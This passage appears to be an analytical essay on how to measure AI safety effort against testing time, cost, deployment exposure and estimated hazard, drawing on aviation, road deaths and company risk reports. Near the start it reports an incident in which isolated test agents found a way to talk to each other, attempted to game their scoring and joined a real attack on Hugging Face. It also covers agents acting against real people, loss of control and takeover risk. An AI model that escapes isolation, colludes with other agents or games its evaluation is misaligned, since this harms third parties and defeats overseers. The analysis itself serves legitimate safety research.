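In July 2026 an OpenAI evaluation led to a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate with each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring. METR had reported cheating by one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, less than two weeks before the test began.

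Measured by test hours or number of tests, this was a great deal of safety effort, but it harmed a third party, partly because of its scale. If each agent had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a gap in its isolation, a test with 100 agents would have a 1 percent chance of at least one escape, and a test with 20,000 agents would have an 86 percent chance. At OpenAI the agents also told one another about the gap, so hundreds of them could use it after a single discovery.

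The investigation was brief for an incident of this size. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, four more than planned, and used about $400,000 of free access to AI models. They had some 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. This work also counts as safety effort, so an accident during testing can raise a company's total.

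During one of UK AISI's hacking evaluations, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs evaluations. Measured in test hours, the pause would count as a loss of safety effort, although continuing without better security would probably have been more dangerous.

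Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, concluded that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. The Hugging Face attack supports his conclusion, since the agents included an internal OpenAI model. For this kind of harm, the time between the end of training and release is the wrong period to measure, and testing has to begin before training ends.

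### The case for fewer days per release

Developers can reasonably argue that a release now needs fewer days of testing than it did in 2023, because they can automate much of the work and reuse tests. METR has made this easier for others by publishing Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a very large scale (METR, *June 2026 progress report*, 2026).

Suppose a set of tests takes B days to build and r days to run, and lasts n releases before it becomes too easy. The average testing time per release is r + B/n. If B is 60 and r is 2, the average is 62 days when the tests last one release, 14 days when they last five, and 5 days when they last twenty. Average testing time could therefore fall from 62 days to 5 without any loss of quality, provided the old tests still work on the twentieth model. If they don't, a developer that still averages 5 days is testing less thoroughly than before.

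Small updates can also need less testing than new models. When METR assessed GPT-5, it considered further incremental development too, and concluded that the dangers it studied were very unlikely to arise without a dramatic break in the trend. METR could build on this when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. Evaluators can save time before a release by testing a similar model that is available earlier. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* discusses this option but treats how similar the model must be as an open question.

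The invented developer's testing looks better when measured against capability gains. Suppose the task horizon of its models doubles three times a year. With two releases and 180 days of testing, it spends 60 days on each doubling, and with twenty releases and 300 days, it spends 100. If the horizon instead doubles six times a year, 300 days of testing allows only 50 per doubling. Frequent small releases can justify shorter tests, but faster overall progress cancels the gain in testing time per doubling.

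A model's capabilities can change a lot even when its name changes little. Claude Opus 4.6 had a task horizon roughly two and a half times that of Opus 4.5, yet the UK institute had three working days to test it, compared with eight days for Opus 4.5. The shorter testing time is hard to justify on the grounds that the update was minor.

*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* argues that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and that Anthropic's formal testing can't keep up with its models' capabilities. If a model and its automated tester share a blind spot, running more automated tests will not reveal it. Automation is a good reason to spend fewer days on routine tests, but not on surprising results, which people still have to interpret.

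### Testing cost against training cost

Testing costs little compared with training. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that METR and Apollo have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million, and that a large company would spend about $25 million to do the same work itself. The post expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1 percent to the lower figure. People at AI companies told its author that the true cost was probably about ten times higher, or 1 percent, because of staff, complexity and delay.

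The estimate depends heavily on the training cost. The $25 million for testing is 5 percent of the roughly $500 million that Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024. If spending on final runs had since tripled every year, as OpenAI's total compute spending roughly has, it would be $4.5 billion in 2026, and testing would cost 0.6 percent as much. Testing would cost less than a thousandth as much as all research compute, which would be about $45 billion by the same reasoning. The original figure is therefore about right if "training" means the whole research effort, and several times too low if it means the runs that produce finished models.

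Even the higher figures suggest that a large developer can easily afford this much testing. They don't show that it is enough, because the estimate starts from what two small nonprofits spend. METR's budget would not cover many tests of the kind Canal described.

Delay probably costs developers more than testing does. If a new model would have raised Anthropic's $11.6 billion revenue for the second quarter of 2026 by 5 percent, waiting four weeks (the EU's 20 business days) would have cost the company about $180 million, seven times the $25 million for testing. The 5 percent is invented, but a company in this position would save far more by shortening the delay than by employing fewer testers. METR doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, so an outside test can require little from a company beyond time and access to the model.

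## Safety effort relative to the scale of deployment

Most testing ends around the time a model is released, but the model can cause harm for as long as people use it. A model with 300 million users has more chances to cause harm than one with 3 million. One way to account for this is to divide safety effort by exposure, the amount of use through which harm can occur.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define exposure as the opportunity for harm. They argue that a raw count of AI incidents combines how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often each use does damage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that crash counts for self-driving cars can't be used to estimate risk without knowing how far the cars drove, and that severe crashes are so rare that showing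 a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

### Units of exposure

The deployment of autonomous cars can be measured in miles driven, but *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, from Tech Policy Press, says that almost no other use of AI has such an obvious unit. The scale of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio and video) could be measured by the number of files, people who saw them, or settings in which they could do harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses California's records of autonomous miles for cars, but for deepfakes it uses the "stars" that users give to open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to estimate how much software is installed. Stars are a crude proxy, since a star takes little effort to give and one installed program can make thousands of fakes.

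The scale of deployment for chatbots and agents can be measured by users, queries, tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), hours of autonomous operation, or the systems an agent can reach. These measures can grow at very different rates. The hypothetical developer's users grew from 100 to 150 million in a year, while its safety compute grew 2.4-fold. Suppose each user also sent twice as many queries, each query took five times as many tokens, and customers ran agents for 40 times as many hours.

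| Unit of exposure | Growth in exposure | Change in safety effort per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Users | × 1.5 | × 1.6 |
| Queries | × 3 | × 0.8 |
| Tokens | × 15 | × 0.16 |
| Hours of autonomous operation | × 40 | × 0.06 |

The systems an AI agent can reach are the hardest part of deployment scale to count. An agent that can move a company's money can do far more damage than one that can edit only one folder, even if both run for the same number of hours.

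According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, the EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT reported 159 million for the six months to March 2026. User counts are easy to collect and fit rules on illegal content reasonably well, but someone who asks for one recipe a month counts the same as someone who confides in a chatbot every night.

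### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

Accidents are harms from a model that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as giving bad health advice, and they grow roughly in proportion to use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. At that scale, the percentages amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

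These people are exposed to possible harm but not necessarily harmed, because that depends on how ChatGPT replies. OpenAI estimates that its update cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about self-harm by 65 percent. If these conversations increase in proportion to users, the number of users could grow 2.9-fold before the total number of unsatisfactory replies returned to its old level. The 65 percent is uncertain, since OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement matter a lot for such rare conversations, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Dividing by the number of users still makes sense for accidents, though dividing by the number of conversations would usually be better.

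Serious misuse depends more on whether the few people who intend harm have access than on the total number of users. Suppose 1,000 people in the world would use a certain model to attack computer networks. Perhaps none of them can get it if the developer offers it only to vetted customers, but all of them can if it is open to everyone. If the open service then grows from 100 to 300 million users, there are still only 1,000 attackers, so attackers per million users fall from 10 to 3.3 without any safety work. Safety effort per user is therefore a poor measure of protection from serious misuse. A service with 50,000 users needs strong safeguards if the 1,000 attackers are among them.

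AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026) reports that, of the 832 accounts Anthropic studied over a year, 560 used AI to write malware and only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already broken into. There may be many more such accounts, but they are probably a tiny fraction of users.

Some misuse grows with use because ordinary users take part. After an update in late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok let people sexualise photographs of real women and minors. TIME cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. The number of users matters a great deal in this case because the safeguard was the only barrier.

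Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it, may involve no customers. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began during a test inside OpenAI. Safety effort per customer is undefined for a model with no customers, and it would make releasing the model look as if it created an exposure that already existed. The number of agents, the hours they run unsupervised and the systems they can reach are much better denominators, if they include the developer's own use.

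### Rates in aviation and on the roads

Aviation has better data on exposure than almost any other industry, but its rates can still be misleading. Airlines flew more in 2025 than in 2024, yet accidents fell from 95 to 85, according to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Fatal accidents fell from 10 to 4, or from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, and deaths per billion passengers from 65 to 78, because one crash killed 260 people. Without that crash, the rate would have been about 26.

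Flying therefore became safer per flight and more dangerous per passenger in the same year, but neither change is strong evidence about the underlying risk. If the risk had not changed, 14 fatal accidents over two years would split 10 and 4, or more unevenly in the same direction, about 9 percent of the time. The counts also depend on how an accident is defined. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 2025 rather than 85, and its count of fatal accidents rose from seven to eight.

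A rate per flight also gives a small accident the same weight as a large one. This is a problem for AI, where incidents may be getting more severe. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compare an index of incidents with an index of usage and find usage growing much faster. But they think the worst incidents are getting worse, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A fall in incidents per use would not be very reassuring if each incident did more damage.

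Road deaths show what happens over decades. The figures come from *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table by the US highway agency, FHWA.

| Period | Miles driven | Deaths per 100 million miles | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 to 1972 | × 10.3 | 16.98 to 4.41 (−74%) | 20,771 to 55,600 (× 2.7) |
| 1972 to 2024 | × 2.6 | 4.41 to 1.19 (−73%) | 55,600 to 39,254 (−29%) |

The death rate fell by almost the same proportion in both periods, but deaths nearly tripled in the first because driving grew so fast, and fell in the second, when driving grew more slowly. AI use has been growing more like driving in the first period, but much faster. The number of people in the EU using ChatGPT's search feature each month rose from 11.2 million in OpenAI's October 2024 figures to 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately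 41 million monthly users in the EU*. Euronews (2025) reported that it had reached 120.4 million by the end of September 2025.

Even with good data, the choice of unit changes the result. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* shows that the US road death rate rose 11.3 percent per vehicle, 12.6 percent per person and 15 percent per mile between 2019 and 2023. Announcements can also blur the difference between rates and totals. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* reports 36,640 deaths and 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate was the second-lowest on record, but the agency's table lists fewer deaths in every year from 2009 to 2015.

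### A falling rate and a rising total

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and seriously harms 10 in every million each year, or 1,000 people. Its developer halves that rate to 5 in every million, but the number of users triples to 300 million. The chatbot now seriously harms 1,500 people a year, 50% more than before.

If exposure grows by a factor of n and harm per unit of exposure changes by a factor of r, total harm changes by a factor of n × r. In this example, total harm grows by a factor of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. To keep the total at 1,000, the developer would have had to cut the rate by two-thirds, to about 3.3 per million.

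Mengesha and colleagues would classify this case as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per exposure is flat or falling. They treat this pattern as a sign that safeguards are working and recommend continued monitoring. That is a reasonable reading of the safeguards, but the label could easily give false reassurance to someone who cares about total harm. American roads from 1925 to 1972 would also count as mitigating. Mengesha and colleagues call the opposite pattern "concentrating". It occurred in 2020, when Americans drove 11 percent fewer miles but road deaths rose 7 percent, and deaths per mile rose by a fifth.

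The rate matters most to a person deciding whether to use the chatbot. The total matters more to a hospital that treats the injured, or to a regulator deciding how much attention the problem needs. But the total can mislead if the 200 million new users would otherwise have gotten worse advice elsewhere. In that case, the chatbot harms 500 more people, but fewer people might be harmed overall.

### Economies of scale in safeguards

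If the same developer had doubled its safety effort, its effort per user would have fallen by a third, but each user could still have become safer, because some safeguards take less effort per use as use grows.

A filter that blocks dangerous requests, like a reusable set of tests, costs a lot to build and a little for each use. Suppose it costs $10 million to build and 0.02 cents per query to run. The total cost per query is 0.12 cents over 10 billion queries and 0.03 cents over 100 billion. Effort per query, measured by spending, falls by 75 percent, though every query passes through the same filter. The cost per query can't fall below 0.02 cents unless the filter becomes cheaper to run.

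Human review takes more work as the number of queries grows. If a filter passes one query in 100,000 to a person who spends ten minutes on it, 10 billion queries require about 17,000 hours of work and 100 billion require about 170,000. A company that keeps the same staff through that increase must cut its review to one minute per case or leave nine in ten cases unread. The work of responding to incidents also grows with their number, and a hard case can occupy skilled people for weeks.

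Real safeguards combine both kinds of work. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes running several classifiers at once during a conversation, each designed to detect a particular harm, and comparing uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. The image comparison produced 12,614 (84 percent) of the 15,079 child-safety reports Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, and a classifier for new material produced 2,018 (Anthropic, 2026). Only 193 concerned matters such as grooming, trafficking or imminent danger to a child, which are probably the hardest for software to judge. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* similarly describes automated tools with human oversight.

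The cost per query does not measure some disadvantages of scale. A filter that misses 1 percent of dangerous requests lets through ten times as many when it receives ten times as many. When everyone relies on one filter, anyone who finds a way around it can use that method everywhere. Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies' models account for more than 80 percent of deployments, so a single defect could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

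### What companies publish about enforcement

Developers publish few figures for calculating the ratio of safety work to use. The best series is probably Anthropic's count of banned accounts. The table combines the company's July 2026 figures with those in its February 2025 and January 2026 reports. The appeals figures for late 2025 come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post that cites the company's report.

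| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

In the first half of 2025, between the first two rows, Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals, or 5.1 per 100.

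Bans grew almost eightfold from late 2025 to early 2026, and appeals grew by nearly the same factor. Software can ban eight times as many accounts with little extra labour, but each appeal calls for someone to reconsider a decision. At ten minutes each, the appeals of late 2025 would have occupied about 10 full-time reviewers, and those of early 2026 about 70. The share of appeals that succeeded also tripled, perhaps because Anthropic made more mistakes or became more willing to admit them.

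Ban counts can't show whether Claude became safer, because Anthropic does not report user numbers alongside them. Not all bans are about safety, since Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from countries it does not serve. An eightfold rise in bans could mean more abuse, better detection or more fake accounts.

OpenAI's reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children can be roughly compared with its number of users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, a rise of 69 percent. If worldwide use grew by more than that, reports per user fell. Monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search grew almost fourfold over roughly the same period, from 41.3 million to 159 million. If worldwide use grew as fast, reports per user fell by more than half. But search was new at the start of this period, so it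 probably grew faster than ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI can also make several reports about one person or image, and a fall in reports per user could mean that a smaller share of users abuse the service or that OpenAI catches a smaller share of those who do.

### Judging risk against competitors

Some companies judge their safeguards partly by what their rivals do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. In these frameworks, at least six organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly considered marginal risk relative to competitors' models, meaning the risk a model adds to that baseline rather than the total risk. The reasoning is that strict safeguards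 on one company's model protect nobody if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI's framework allowed weaker safeguards only if the company rigorously confirmed that the rival had released such a model, judged that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announced it, and remained more protective than the rival. Under Anthropic's framework, the company might lower its safeguards because its own addition to the risk would be small, and it would then press the US government to act.

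Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these judgements reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, it had not yet determined whether its own model needed them. It would know much less about a rival's model, whose safeguards may be secret.

Even with perfect information, lowering safeguards leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues list three:

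- Attackers know about the rival's risky model. Many may know only the most famous chatbot.
- They can switch to it easily. An open model that users have to run themselves may demand computing power and skill they lack.
- They gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because models have different strengths.

The companies' argument is sound when all three conditions hold. A determined, well-informed attacker who has a capable open model loses little when another company blocks him.

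For accidents, the argument fails even if the rival's model is much less safe. Accidents harm the ordinary users of each product, who don't seek out the most dangerous one. Suppose a careful company and a careless one each have 100 million users. Each year the careful company harms 1 user per million and the careless one harms 5, for a total of 600 people. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards until it harms 4 per million, it is still safer than its rival, but the total rises to 900. Even if all of the rival's customers then switched to it, the total would be 800. The total depends on each company's rate of harm and number of users, not just on which company is safer.

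The argument applies even less well to loss of control. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1 percent chance of causing loss of control, a second could double that chance, and that escaped models might exchange code or strategies.

The comparison also changes what counts as enough safety effort. The hypothetical developer had 12 units of the 24 required, a coverage ratio of 0.5. If it adopts a weaker rival's risk level as its own and the required effort falls to 10 units, its ratio rises to 1.2, although it has done nothing more to protect anyone.

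A single careless company could therefore lower the standard for the whole industry. Williams and colleagues note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. They also describe a slower way for standards to fall, in which each company accepts a small increase in risk and nobody keeps track of the total. Ten decisions that each raised total risk by 3 percent would together raise it by 34 percent.

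## Safety effort relative to estimated hazard

The number of users, a capability score and the size of a research budget are useful denominators only to the extent that they track danger. A developer that knew how hazardous its systems were could ignore these measures. Hazard depends on what a model can do, how many people use it and how much freedom its agents have, and also on things that none of the other measures capture, such as whether the model would deceive its developer.

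Estimated hazard is the hardest denominator to obtain. A developer can estimate the rate of common harms, such as bad health advice, by checking a sample of conversations, but this does not work for catastrophes that have not happened. Suppose three companies each have a 1 percent chance every month of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all three get through a year without one is 0.99³⁶, or about 70 percent. If the hazard were a hundred times lower, the chance would be nearly 100 percent. A year without a catastrophe therefore raises the odds of the lower figure relative to the higher one by a factor of only about 1.4. Estimates of the worst hazards have to come from judgement, tests and theory.

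### How much a society should spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, works out how much spending an estimated probability of catastrophe justifies. Jones first compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade. Jones grants that the comparison is loose and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount for Covid, so he builds a model instead.

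In the model, a typical person lives through one period of about ten years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Until then she divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk. She should keep moving money towards reducing the risk until the last dollar spent there is worth only as much to her as the last dollar she consumes. Jones turns this condition into a formula:

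s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income she spends on reducing the risk, and δ is the remaining probability of extinction. η is the effectiveness of spending, or the percentage by which δ falls when spending rises by 1 percent. V is the value of the rest of her life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, and Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so V is about 180.

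With deliberately low values of 0.01 for η and 1 percent for δ, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. Jones then gives a fuller calculation that specifies how risk responds to spending. He assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This is much higher than 1.8 percent mainly because η is 0.275 under these assumptions, 27 times the low value, though no data support either value of η.

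Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was so small or the spending so ineffective that even the first dollar was not worth it. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

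These figures give no weight to future generations. When Jones values one future generation the size of today's population, the baseline answer rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

### Which input matters most

Jones's equation uses only the product of the probability of extinction, the removable share of it and the value of life, so halving any one of them has the same effect. This is why he gets 8.3 percent of GDP both when he halves the baseline risk and when he halves the value of a life to $5 million. The probability changes the answer most in practice, because people disagree about it much more than about the value of a life. Jones's baseline is 1 percent, but he cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose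 median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

The table shows how the answer changes with the probability when the other inputs stay at their baseline values. Jones calculated the figures for 0.5, 1 and 2 percent, and the rest come from solving his equation.

| Probability of extinction without spending | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
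| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 5% | about 33% |
| 10% | about 40% |

The model's optimal spending is zero when the probability is below about 0.24 percent. Two people who accept everything else in the model can therefore disagree about whether to spend nothing or two-fifths of GDP, if one puts the risk at 0.1 percent and the other at 10 percent.

The removable share of the risk is also very uncertain, and changing it from 20 to 80 percent raises the best level of spending from 5.9 to 20.8 percent. If spending a year's GDP removes only 20 percent of the removable risk, instead of 50, the best level falls to 7.2 percent because the money achieves less. If it removes 80 percent, the best level also falls, to 12.5 percent, because less money is enough.

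Even the cautious end of Jones's results, 1 percent of US GDP, is far above current spending. It comes to about $850 a person, or roughly $290 billion a year. The 13 philanthropic funders in Manifund's bulletin expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. If they and the developers together spent $10 billion, the coverage ratio would be about 0.03. The $290 billion is not a budget for safety research, which could not absorb that much. Income that a country gave up by slowing AI down could reasonably count as safety effort too, as lost economic activity does in Jones's figure for Covid.

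Jones also calculates how much safety spending is best for society as a whole. A developer bears only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has much less reason to spend. He thinks the result would almost certainly be inefficient without government intervention, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Limiting the risk itself

A regulator can also cap risk directly instead of measuring effort. AI Futures Project considers this the best of its options for slowing frontier AI, though harder to carry out than requiring a minimum share of compute for safety. The government would appoint several independent assessors with employee-level access to each company. Each assessor would estimate the risk from the company's operations over a specific future period. The regulator would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company,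 and require each company's average to stay below the limit.

The assessors would work from safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators in nuclear power and other dangerous industries have long had to make them. An AI developer might argue that its model is incapable of some harm, or that monitors would catch the model if it tried, and the assessors would judge how much doubt remained. A company with a strong case could keep improving its models.

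The group gives an example of what the limit might be during the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. In this example, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The limit might reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China. For three companies, this works out to an average of about 1 percent a month each, since three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months and 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ is about 42 percent.

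The example is only illustrative. A ceiling is meant to slow development, which lengthens the period of danger and so requires a lower ceiling. If the period grew from 18 months to 36, each company would have to stay below about 0.5 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent. The group also expects less risk early in the period than late, so the highest monthly limit would be above the average.

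AI Futures Project calls a hazard of 1 percent a month enormously high in one sense, and compares it with aviation. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, allows each aircraft at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Over a 730-hour month, 1 percent is about one in 73,000 an hour, or nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit. The comparison is a little unfair to AI companies, because the limit applies to each aircraft and thousands fly at once. With 10,000 aircraft always in the air, the limit would allow one catastrophic failure about every 11 years. At 1 percent a month, the average wait for an AI takeover would be about 8 years for each company. The frequencies are similar, but an aircraft failure kills at most a few hundred people, while an AI takeover would end human control permanently.

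Under a risk ceiling, a company gets credit for lowering risk in ways that a count of effort would miss, such as switching to a safer but less efficient algorithm or withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving. Required effort is defined as the effort needed to bring risk down to the ceiling. If extra effort always lowers risk, a company that stays under the ceiling therefore has a coverage ratio of at least 1, whatever it spends.

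The disadvantage is that the measure depends entirely on the assessors. Companies would press them to find low risks, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Because a risk estimate is a judgement, outsiders would struggle to prove that it was biased, whereas a false report of compute is easier to expose. AI Futures Project also worries that companies would concentrate on near-term risk and neglect research whose benefits come later. These problems are serious, and they are worst when assessors estimate the absolute level of risk, which a ceiling requires.

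### Hazard before and after safeguards

Assessors who study a company in operation estimate the hazard that remains after its safeguards. A ceiling should apply to this estimate, but safety effort should not be divided by it, because the estimate already reflects that effort.

Suppose a model has a hazard of 8 percent a year without safeguards, and 10 units of safety effort reduce this to 1 percent. A manager who planned next year's effort from the 1 percent might decide the model was fairly harmless, cut the effort, and bring back most of the 8 percent. The trend in effort divided by remaining hazard would also be misleading, because this ratio would quadruple if the company doubled its effort and halved the remaining hazard.

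Required safety effort has to be estimated from the hazard without safeguards. Jones's model separates this hazard from the risk that remains after spending, with a probability of 1 percent before spending and 0.67 percent after. His formula for spending, s, includes the remaining risk, but only together with the effectiveness of spending at that same level, and finding the best level requires the 1 percent figure.

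The model also includes some risk that spending can't remove. In the baseline case, spending can remove only half of the 1 percent risk, so the risk can't fall below 0.5 percent. If a regulator set the ceiling at 0.4 percent, no finite effort would be enough, so the coverage ratio would be zero for any budget. The developer could comply only by delaying the system or not building it.

The hazard without safeguards is easiest to estimate for misuse, because testers can study a version of the model without its filters, as at least one outside tester did with GPT-5. It is much harder to estimate for misalignment, because nobody can remove the training that made a model behave well without changing the rest of the model. A workable compromise is to count only the measures around the trained model, such as monitors, classifiers and access limits, as safeguards. This understates the work that went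 into the training, but different assessors could at least apply it consistently.

The remaining hazard should still be reported alongside the coverage ratio, because safeguards can fail without any change in effort. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The gap did not make the model more capable, and the company presumably spent as much on the classifier as before, so a ratio of effort to required effort would not have shown the problem.

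### Companies that rate their own hazard

Companies often produce the hazard estimates themselves because they have the most information, but they also have the most to lose from a high estimate. Anthropic's risk reports rate several kinds of danger in words. In the August 2026 report, the company raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing a lot of alarming information that it did not have to, provided it is not leaving out the worst.

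METR reviewed several of these reports in 2026 and generally agreed with the ratings, but not with all of the arguments for them. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible. It found most of the evidence clearly presented but disputed parts of the reasoning.

METR (2026) was more critical of the February report's section on the danger that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR found provided little evidence about the overall risk because it was too small and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before fully automating it.

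METR accepted the "very low" rating because of its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a field of research. It would probably have rejected the rating based on the report alone. The small survey sample was a weakness. Anthropic surveyed 16 people for the Opus 4.6 system card, and even if 16 randomly chosen people all said no, as many as 17 percent of the staff could still think the answer was yes.

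The estimate was also out of date by the time METR published its review in May. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the conclusions apply only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview in April. A coverage ratio based on the February report would have left out the company's most dangerous model.

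For the August report, METR staff reviewed the section on misalignment using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But readers never see vetoed reviews, so published reviews may not fairly represent what reviewers think. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future.

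METR had much more access when it reviewed the August section on research and development, and it thought the public report understated how much AI was speeding up the research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Its private central estimate was just below twofold, and it thought a larger speed-up plausible, though it considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one private indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

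The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded in November that Anthropic had already met this condition. A few days later, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Someone who worked out Anthropic's required effort from the public August report would have had no reason to include whatever safeguards the threshold calls for.

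The ratings are also in words, so they can't serve as a denominator. If "very low" meant one chance in a thousand and "low" meant one in a hundred, Anthropic's move from the first to the second in its misalignment rating would be a tenfold increase in hazard. If they meant 1 and 2 percent, the hazard would have doubled. Outside reviews don't solve this problem yet. AI Futures Project notes that one of METR's risk assessments contains no numerical estimates, which a ceiling on risk would need.

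### Reporting a coverage ratio over a range

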